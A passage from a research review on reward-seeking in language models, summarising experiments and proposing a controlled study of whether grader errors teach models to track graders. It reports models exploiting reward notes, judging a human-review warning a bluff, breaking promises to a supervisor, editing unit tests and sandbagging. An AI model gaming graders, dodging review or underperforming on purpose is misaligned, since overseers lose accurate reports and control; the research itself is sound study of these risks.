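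Averaged over all 14, the grader's gap against each of the other three authorities rose between the early and late checkpoints, with an estimated probability of 1.000 to three decimal places. The gaps between the other authorities stayed small or changed comparatively little. The probability of a rise was 0.623 for users against leadership, 0.835 for leadership against EU law, and 0.980 for users against EU law, so the last of these control gaps probably did grow.

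The rise also varied by task. It was clear on the short Python tasks, but on a set of standard programming exercises the probabilities of a rise were only 0.60 to 0.81. On coding tasks built around moral dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users more likely fell than rose.

These probabilities account for the limited number of answers sampled, but not for variation between fine-tuning runs, because the researchers fine-tuned each copy only once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within a range of four to six points, though any two of the five document sets shared more than 80% of their documents. All four checkpoints also come from one reinforcement learning run.

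### When honesty depends on the belief

Like the tests by Marks and colleagues, the coding-style tests show whether a model adopts a behavior it believes the grader rewards, but not whether it drops a behavior it believes the grader no longer rewards.

A further experiment by Højmark and colleagues comes closer to testing this. In a task called Broken Promises Coding, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't finish the assignment without it. One copy of the model learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership demands that the task be finished no matter what.

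| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards honesty nearly eliminated this behavior, even though they also described a leadership that wanted the task finished. If the checkpoint had a fixed habit of finishing tasks by any means, it would have kept breaking its promise.

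The documents seem to have made honesty more prominent, since both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less than before. But both copies of the late checkpoint also received documents about honesty, so this can't explain the 78-point difference between them. The scenarios in the documents also resembled the test. A second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap between the copies of the early checkpoint and a large one between the copies of the late checkpoint.

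Nobody knows whether mistaken rewards taught the late checkpoint to break promises. It might instead have learned to finish tasks because finishing usually earned reward, on tasks where the developers wanted it to finish.

### A stray note about reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* varies the conflict in the earlier odd-number transcript, using the same o3 run. A stray note in the prompt hints that odd numbers earn reward, contrary to the user's instruction. The late checkpoint followed the note more often than the early checkpoint or OpenAI's released version of o3.

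The model's response depended on what the note meant. Late in training it also followed notes about a "score" or a "grade", but it didn't pursue the number when the note called it a "cost" or a "loss". It also followed a note written in Brainfuck, a nearly unreadable programming language, after decoding it step by step in its reasoning. A general rule of following any message that promises reward could explain this behavior, but a habit tied to one kind of task, such as dropping the last day from date ranges, couldn't.

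Warnings had less effect than one might expect. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the note when the prompt made clear that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted, or when a check was almost certain. When the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff. A policy that carefully predicts how its answers will be judged should respond strongly to a near-certain check, so the results fit either a model that didn't believe the warning or one with a cruder tendency to pursue anything labeled as reward. The experimenters caution that a model doesn't necessarily believe what a prompt tells it.

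In the discussion of this work, one participant argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such an obvious exploit, so the model was probably pursuing reward for its own sake. Another replied that a model with no safety training has little reason to think that exposing itself would have bad consequences, so either motive could explain the exploit. Contrastive SDF can't distinguish the two motives, because both kinds of model would act on their beliefs about the grader.

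They also disagreed about why the released o3 followed the note less often. Safety training may have removed much of the tendency, or it may have partly taught the model to recognize tests. One participant thought the tendency was clearly not completely gone, since o3 still exploits flawed rewards in ordinary use.

### Grader awareness inside Anthropic's models

According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in the *system card* for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's testing and safety, that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The monitor detected this awareness even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

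Højmark and colleagues report that, according to the card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could tell from the model's internal activity whether an environment was more or less open to exploitation, and that this distinction became stronger during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its reward fell, so the representation had some influence on what the model did.

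However, the card describes that influence as mostly superficial. Suppressing grader awareness reduced some habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no serious rise in misbehavior. Making the training environments look more like ordinary use also changed some of the same coding behaviors, although it reduced grader awareness at most modestly. The model's behavior in training therefore seems to come partly from attention to the grader and partly from other factors, possibly including habits.

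The Fable 5 card also contains rare evidence about grader flaws. Anthropic found considerably more grader awareness in coding environments with a high risk of exploitation than in those with a low risk. We would expect this if exploitable graders encourage models to think about graders. But the two kinds of environment may differ in other ways, such as how visible the tests are, and a model can be aware of a grader without doing what it rewards.

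### Other explanations for the growing gap

The late o3 checkpoint might follow the grader more only because it makes better use of the documents it read. On the ten ethically charged task sets, the late checkpoint mentioned the preferences from the documents in about 11% of its answers with the longest reasoning, and the early one in about 1%. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled those preferences correctly. The gap still grew for all three grader pairings, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten sets, so the comparison relies on very few of them.

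The researchers also considered whether later checkpoints find it harder to believe that users or executives care about quotation marks. They asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were on a 20-point scale. The late checkpoint gave slightly lower scores, by similar amounts for every authority. The researchers treat this as weak evidence, because what a model says about a document may not match how much the model absorbed from it.

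A more serious possibility is that code simply reminds a model of graders. When the o3 checkpoints mentioned the documents in their reasoning on the four original task sets, they almost always mentioned the grader and almost never the other authorities. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law may therefore be small only because the model recalled none of the three. A model that recalled users' preferences as readily as the grader's might follow the users. Højmark and colleagues suggest setting the grader against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code, but they haven't run this test. They point out that the gap also grew on the ethically charged tasks, though the model was still writing code in those.

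The results from prompts are a further reason for caution, because prompts and Contrastive SDF ranked the same checkpoints differently even though both were used to change the same belief. Højmark and colleagues trust Contrastive SDF partly because it gives the order they expected, with reward-seeking rising over training. They have good independent reasons to distrust the prompts, but a ranking they prefer partly because it matches their expectation is weaker evidence for that expectation.

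### Whether grader errors were the cause

Two models trained by Redwood Research provide the closest link between a faulty grader and sensitivity to graders in general. Redwood trained both with reinforcement learning on coding tasks in which they could edit the unit tests, and both learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues then compared each model's average grader gap on comprehensions with that of the original model. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

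None of the synthetic documents mentioned editing tests. A narrow rule such as "change the test file" wouldn't make a model's behavior depend on whether the grader favors comprehensions, so the gpt-oss model seems to have learned something broader. The Kimi model learned the same sort of exploit with far less change in its gap, which suggests that a model can learn an exploit without tracking its grader very much. Redwood similarly had the impression that the gpt-oss model had reasoned about reward more openly and learned to seek it faster. The documents about OpenAI's grader and leadership may also have affected Kimi less because another company developed it.

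But this comparison can't show that the editable tests caused the rise, because it doesn't include versions of the same models trained on the same tasks with tests they couldn't edit. The rise could be an effect of reinforcement learning on unit tests in general.

The o3 results leave the same question open. One commenter suggested that models learn concepts such as tests, evaluators and success criteria in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning strengthens these concepts wherever they help produce rewarded answers. Unit tests, or instructions that sound like a school assignment, might be enough to activate them. Reinforcement learning could strengthen these concepts even with a flawless grader, because thinking about the tests can also help a model write correct code.

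Grader errors could still affect which party the model follows in a conflict, because each mistaken reward reinforces siding with the grader. Højmark and colleagues did not vary the number or kind of errors the o3 graders made. They compared checkpoints by amount of training, which does not isolate the effect of grader errors, because a later checkpoint has had more practice and more exposure to tests as well as more opportunities to be rewarded by mistake.

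## An experiment that could decide between the two outcomes

To find out whether grader errors cause grader tracking, researchers have to change the errors and hold everything else fixed. They also have to test the trained models on cases where a habit and a prediction about the grader lead to different answers. Several groups have proposed or built parts of such an experiment.

### Predicting what training will fail to use

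In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra describes evidence that would change her mind about the training game. Researchers would first show that a pretrained model has a capability, such as recognizing red. They would describe a training procedure that should favor using it, such as rewarding the model whenever it approaches a red object. Before training, they would predict that the model will not use the capability and will do something else specific, such as approach purple objects. Then they would train the model and check the prediction.

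Cotra would want many successes of this kind, in different domains. In her view, anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a specific way that gradient descent falls short, and should be able to predict such shortfalls repeatedly. In 2022 she thought she could learn little from experiments on existing models, because they lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the game. She compared this to aliens experimenting on mice to learn whether humans will conquer them. Her objection is much weaker now that some models reason about graders in writing.

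For grader errors, the relevant capability is working out what a grader will accept from a description of it. Someone who expects a model to learn only habits should predict that it will earn the mistaken rewards it encounters in training but won't use this capability when the grader has a new error.

The result of this check can depend on when it is made. In four runs of *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the researchers planted two exploits, one that the model wrote more often and one that the judge accepted more often. As they had predicted before training, the model first took up the exploit it wrote more often. In three of the runs, it began using the other exploit 10 to 130 steps later and had switched to it by step 300. In those runs, only an early check would have found an opportunity that training had failed to use.

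### Setting the skill gap and the prior

*Physics of RL* proposes experiments on small models in which researchers set the quantities of its toy model themselves. The post's author thinks it would be hopeless to extract them from existing training runs, where nobody can study one assumption at a time. The proposed steps are:

1. Choose tasks, or fine-tune the model, so that reasoning about reward gives a known advantage on some of them. This sets the skill gap.
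2. Fine-tune the model to reason about reward more often at the start, because a small experiment can't wait for a rare habit of thought to appear.
3. Train on one environment at a time, and check whether reward-seeking spreads along an S-shaped curve and spreads faster when the gap is larger.
4. Measure how far reasoning about reward, and ordinary task skills, carry over to environments left out of training.
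5. Train on several environments together, and check whether reward-seeking then wins from a lower starting level.

The fourth step would test the weakest part of the argument from task diversity, the assumption that reward-seeking transfers better than the habit of doing what the user asked. However, the proposal sorts attempts by whether they contain reasoning about reward, and the o3 checkpoints sometimes acted on a grader's preferences without mentioning them, so the experiment also needs a test of behavior. The proposal also leaves open where the skill gap comes from. Planting errors in the grader is one way to create it, and it is the one relevant to this report's question.

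### Experiments that already vary the errors

Egashira and colleagues showed why an experiment should vary the structure of the grader's errors separately from their number. One of their graders accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. When they changed it to accept only the wrong answers on one side, it made fewer errors at the start of training, but the models ended up worse at arithmetic.

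Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time in a language-model judge, so that it gave a bonus for particular words, blessings, self-praise or a certain format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two data sets and recorded the bonus separately from the rest of the score. In six of the eight settings the model began to exploit the bias between steps 68 and 478, and in the other two it never did. Exploitation tended to start later when the rewarded feature was associated with poor answers early in training, though this pattern is based on only six runs.

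*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* is the best model for a controlled comparison. Its two arms used the same tasks, random seeds and amount of compute, and differed only in which tests determined the reward. Each arm had five runs, and the analysis plan was public before the data existed.

These experiments measure accuracy and how often a model exploits the flaw it trained on. Habits can explain both, so the experiments need further tests after training.

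### The proposed design

The design below is this reference's own synthesis, and its numbers are illustrative. Experimenters train a capable pretrained model on 10,000 short coding tasks, most of which it can already solve. They write the graders and use a separate exact check to record whether each answer does what the user asked. Every prompt briefly and truthfully describes how the tests compute their expected output. The arms of the experiment differ in which tasks the grader gets wrong.

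| Arm | Tasks with a wrong verdict | What predicts the error |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | None | Nothing to predict |
| Random | 200 chosen by lottery, each with its own wrong answer | Nothing |
| Visible cue | 200 that contain a certain word | The word, which has no connection with the grader |
| One fault | 200 date-range tasks whose tests drop the last day | The topic, or the description of the tests |
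| Many faults | 200 tasks with 40 unrelated faults, five tasks for each | The description of the tests, or 40 separate rules |

On each of these 200 tasks, the grader rejects the right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer. The two answers must be incompatible, so that no response can satisfy both this grader and a correct one. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty grader with a correct one on every second training step, the models mostly kept writing the rewarded word alongside correct reasoning. The correct grader did not penalize that word, so its persistence is weak evidence about whether the models had learned the task with exceptions or had learned to track the grader.

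The experimenters then cross these arms with two error rates, 2% and 8%, and two levels of task variety, 4 and 40 kinds of task. The rates give 200 and 800 errors, below and above the 304 at which grader tracking became shorter than a list in the earlier example. The four error structures give 16 combinations, and the arm without errors adds two more, one for each level of variety.

Cotra's essay implies that grader tracking should be most common when many faults are combined with high variety. She expects a capable model to pick up cues about which grader it faces, and to gain more from working out how to earn reward in each new situation than from following a memorized rule. She grants, though, that uncertainty about the grader might make a model act less manipulatively. Some researchers hope that if a model meets many graders with different biases, the errors will cancel out, and honest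 work will be the only strategy that succeeds with all of them. In that case, grader tracking should be no more common in this combination than in the arm without errors.

### What each policy would do on the tests

After training, the experimenters freeze the model and give it five kinds of test item. In the table, "wrong" means the answer the faulty grader accepts or would accept.

| Test item | Task-only | Task-plus-exceptions | Error-rule | Grader-tracking |
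|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training errors, reworded | Right | Wrong if the stored case still matches | Wrong | Wrong |
| New cases of the same fault | Right | Right, unless it matches cases by resemblance | Wrong | Wrong |
| A new fault, described only at test time | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Training errors, reworded, with a notice that the grader has been corrected | Right | Wrong if the stored case still matches | Wrong | Right |
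| No grader: no description, and the user will use the answer directly | Right | Wrong on stored cases | Wrong on the trained fault | No firm prediction, because there is no grader to predict |

The second row doesn't apply to the random arm, which has no fault that could produce new cases. In the arms with random errors and visible cues, the training errors could not be predicted from the description, so a policy that tracks the grader would have to memorize them as facts about the grader.

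Describing a new fault to the model is the best way to tell an error rule from grader tracking. In the earlier example, the tests wrongly round totals down, and the user has asked for the nearest cent. Training never rewarded rounding down, so the model has no stored case or rule for it. Trying harder at the task won't produce it either, because it goes against the user's request. A model that rounds down has probably used what it read about the tests.

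The corrected grader separates the two policies less well. A notice that the tests now include the last day also reminds the model what the user asked for, and this could interrupt a habit. A model can also have both a habit and a tendency to track the grader. It might round down for the new grader but still drop the last day after the correction, so researchers who ran only the correction test would miss the tracking.

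A model could also have learned simply to do whatever any technical note in the prompt describes. To allow for this, half of the new-fault items attribute the same rounding rule to a program that has no part in the grading, such as an old export tool. The tracking score is then

*T* = (rate of rounding down when the tests round down) − (rate of rounding down when the export tool rounds down).

The effect of the errors is *T* in an arm with errors minus *T* in the arm without them. If reinforcement learning makes models attend to tests even when the grader is sound, the subtraction removes that part of *T*.

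### How many items and how many runs

Suppose each arm has one trained model and 200 new-fault items, and the model rounds down on 10% of them in the arm without errors and on 30% in the arm with many faults. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.1 × 0.9/200 + 0.3 × 0.7/200) ≈ 0.039.

The difference of 20 points is about five standard errors, so chance in the choice of items is a very unlikely explanation. (The same calculation applies to a comparison of two values of *T*, but each of those is already a difference, so it needs more items.)

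This shows that the two *models* differ, but the claim is about the two kinds of training. All 200 answers from an arm come from one set of weights, and another run with the same errors could have ended differently. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarize, 5 of 10 runs against the same kind of judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, points to rich-get-richer dynamics as one way a model's starting point can affect the outcome. Early luck with one behavior could have a similar effect.

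Suppose the rate of rounding down varies between runs of the same arm with a standard deviation of 15 points. With *n* runs per arm, the standard error of the difference becomes

√((2 × 0.15² + 0.0015)/*n*),

where 0.0015 is the contribution of the items from the first calculation.

| Runs per arm | Items per run | Standard error | Difference of 20 points, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 21.6 points | 0.9 |
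| 5 | 200 | 9.6 points | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 9.5 points | 2.1 |
| 10 | 200 | 6.8 points | 2.9 |

Doubling the number of runs helps a good deal, but adding items hardly helps, even ten times as many. Very small experiments can't meet a strict threshold for statistical significance, whatever their results. With three runs per arm, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs between the arms, so a two-sided test that compares all these divisions would give a *p*-value of 0.1 even if every run in one arm beat every run in the other. With five runs per arm, the *p*-value can be as low as 0.008.

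The runs should also have separate starting points. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the 33 main runs that began with planted exploits shared only three starting policies, so the paper also counted results by starting policy. The experimenters should report every run, because an average of 30% could mean that all ten models sometimes round down, or that three always do and seven never do.

Running each of the 18 combinations ten times would take 180 runs. A smaller first stage would compare only the five arms at the 2% error rate with 40 kinds of task, which would take 50 runs. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* used 46 runs, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

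### Errors that the model never samples

If the models in one arm produce the wrongly rewarded answers more often than the models in another, the experiment will measure that difference in frequency instead of the effect of the errors' structure. Such answers can be rare in practice. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, only 19 of 174,760 answers from the untrained model matched any of 14 known exploits, and runs that started from such a model showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

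The researchers solved this by first fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. Here, every run, including those without errors, should start with the same kind of fine-tuning, covering the wrong answers from all the arms but not the faults reserved for testing. If the model then gives each wrongly rewarded answer in 10% of its attempts, nearly all 200 errors will produce a reward at least once in ten passes, by the earlier sampling calculation. The experimenters should log each mistaken reward and compare models after equal numbers of these rewards as well as after equal numbers of steps.

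Even with equal totals, the arms differ in how many mistaken rewards each habit can receive. At the model's starting rate, its 16,000 attempts at the 200 faulty tasks earn about 1,600 mistaken rewards. In the arm with one fault, all of them can strengthen a single habit. In the arm with 40 faults, each habit gets about 40, or 160 at the higher error rate. The exploits in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* began to increase rapidly after 234 to 804 rewards. That range may not apply here, since those exploits could earn rewards on any prompt, but it suggests that 40 separate habits might fail to form for lack of practice. A version with five faults would give each habit about 320 rewards, making it a fairer test of whether the model learns separate habits or grader tracking.

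### Models that think the user wants the graded answer

A model that reads that the tests round down may infer that the user wants this too, and round down to be helpful. Its answer would then match that of a grader-tracking policy. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that an evaluation's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model understood that it did. In this experiment, the model's understanding matters a great deal because it separates misreading what the user wants from preferring the grader.

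The user's request should therefore rule out the graded answer and give a reason, such as that customers will be billed from these totals. The experimenters can also ask a fresh copy of the model which answer the user wants, and separately analyze the items where it gets this wrong.

Another control is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that they intend the rewarded behavior, however odd it looks, so that the model never earns reward for knowingly disregarding them. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list by researchers who worked on Contrastive SDF, predicts that this would slow the growth of reward-seeking without stopping it. It might even speed up the growth where the model hadn't noticed a conflict. Running the arm with many faults both with and without this message would test the prediction. If the tracking score rises only without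 the message, the models have probably learned to put the grader ahead of the user. If it rises equally in both versions, the conflict mattered less than practice at predicting tests.

### Exploits the model already knew

Some behavior that seems to be learned in training may have been there before. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, for example, models already wrote wrong programs before training. The paper extends the point to measurements inside a model, which can rise because training selected a tendency the model already had.

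The experimenters should therefore run every test item on the model after the preparatory fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. They should prefer faults that no programmer would expect, such as tests that sort names by their second letter, because the model can't have learned a habit of following these in pretraining. They also need to show that the starting model can work out the accepted answer from the description when asked, which is the first step of Cotra's test. Otherwise, a failure to round down might only mean that the model didn't understand the description.

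### Suspicion of a test

A prompt in which what the user wants conflicts with what the grader rewards can make a model suspect that it is being evaluated. The proposed design reduces this risk because every training prompt included a description of the tests, so the model is used to seeing one. In the experiment, the description should appear in the same place and style as in training, and should reveal the fault in the tests through an ordinary detail, such as a line of test code, instead of stating the conflict outright.

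Contrastive SDF is a second way to deliver the same information. If the two methods give different results, the results depend partly on the method, and the experimenters should be slower to draw conclusions about the models. Training on synthetic documents can also instill a belief other than the intended one. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* reports a test of whether Kimi K2.5 would underperform on purpose after being taught that a high benchmark score would lead developers to make it unlearn its skills. Some of the model's reasoning showed that it believed the unlearning had already happened, and it did badly because it thought it wasn't smart enough. The paper suggests giving the original and the altered model a large set of unrelated prompts to see whether anything besides the intended belief has changed.

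The items without a grader should look like ordinary requests from people who have a use for the answer. Unit tests and test-like instructions may remind a model of grading, as a reader of the work by Højmark and colleagues suggested.

### General habits of cheating

Learning one way to cheat can make a model more willing to cheat in others, as happened with the GPT-OSS model that EleutherAI fine-tuned. In earlier work on reward tampering, Anthropic trained models on a series of increasingly serious exploits. Models that had learned to flatter users' political views went on to alter a checklist to hide unfinished work, without further training. Such a model might exploit the new fault because it tends to take any available shortcut.

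Passing tests with the described fault should therefore take more work than giving the right answer. Rounding down is about as easy as rounding properly, so a better fault would be tests that expect an extra sorting step the user has asked the model to leave out. Laziness would not explain why a model added that step.

Some items should also offer two shortcuts, such as hardcoding the outputs shown in the prompt or skipping the check on invalid inputs. The model should be able to tell from the item's description which shortcut the tests would catch and which they would miss, and this should vary across items. A model with a general habit of cheating will take whichever shortcut it finds easier, while a grader-tracking model will take the one the tests would miss. On items where the tests catch both shortcuts, the grader-tracking model should do the task honestly.

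### Measurements inside the model

Internal measurements can help where behavior is ambiguous, especially when a model gives the wrong answer on new cases of a trained fault. The model could reach that answer through an error rule or through a prediction about the tests, but the two should depend on different internal representations.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used pairs of contrasting sentences to find a direction in a model's activations associated with taking shortcuts. Penalizing attempts that scored high on this direction during training cut the rate of exploitation in Phi-4-mini from 99.9% to 24.9%. Suppressing the direction only while the model wrote its answers cut the rate to 72.3%.

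Researchers could use the model from before reinforcement learning to look for a direction that represents what the tests accept, by comparing pairs of descriptions that differ only in that respect. They would then suppress that direction in the trained model. If the trained model was tracking the grader, it should stop giving the wrong answer on both the new fault and the trained one. If it had instead learned an error rule, it should keep dropping the last day from date ranges.

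Activity along such a direction does not by itself show that a model tracks its grader, because any model that reads a description of the tests will represent that description somewhere. If the exploitation continues after researchers suppress the direction, that is also only weak evidence for a habit. The shortcut direction clearly mattered to Phi-4-mini, yet most of the exploitation survived when the researchers suppressed that direction while the model was writing. Before they could count such a result as good evidence for a habit, they would need to show that the method works on a model known to track its grader.

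### Results that would leave the question open

The behavioral tests need the same kind of check. If no arm shows a rise in *T*, the models may have learned only habits, or the items may be too weak to detect tracking. The experimenters should therefore build comparison models by fine-tuning on examples that follow the described grader in 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of cases. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* asks for models with adjustable tendencies like these, because each model built for that paper could only confirm whether the researchers had recovered the goal they trained into it. If *T* rises steadily across the comparison models but stays flat in the arms with errors, the null result is evidence that the models in those arms did not learn to track the grader.

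A rise of the same size in every arm, including the one without errors, would suggest that reinforcement learning in general causes it, though errors could still have an effect in longer training. Equal rises in only the arms with errors would be harder to interpret. Any reward for disregarding the user may teach a model to side with the grader, whatever the structure of the error. Or the random errors may have made the model less reliable in general, in which case it should also make more mistakes on ordinary tasks unrelated to the described fault.

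The strongest evidence for grader tracking would be a high *T* in the arm with many faults and a low *T* in the arms with one fault or a visible cue. That result would show that varied, predictable errors can teach a model to track a grader when the training prompts describe its tests. It would not show whether the same happens when the tests are hidden, as they usually are in real coding tasks. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the training without the descriptions and let the model infer the faults from its rewards and general knowledge.

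A negative result would be similarly limited if it came from one small model. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few use models above 32 billion parameters. EleutherAI's Qwen and GPT-OSS models differed sharply in how readily they carried exploits over to new problems. A habit in a small Qwen model would therefore be weak evidence about a model that already reasons about its grader before training on the planted errors begins.
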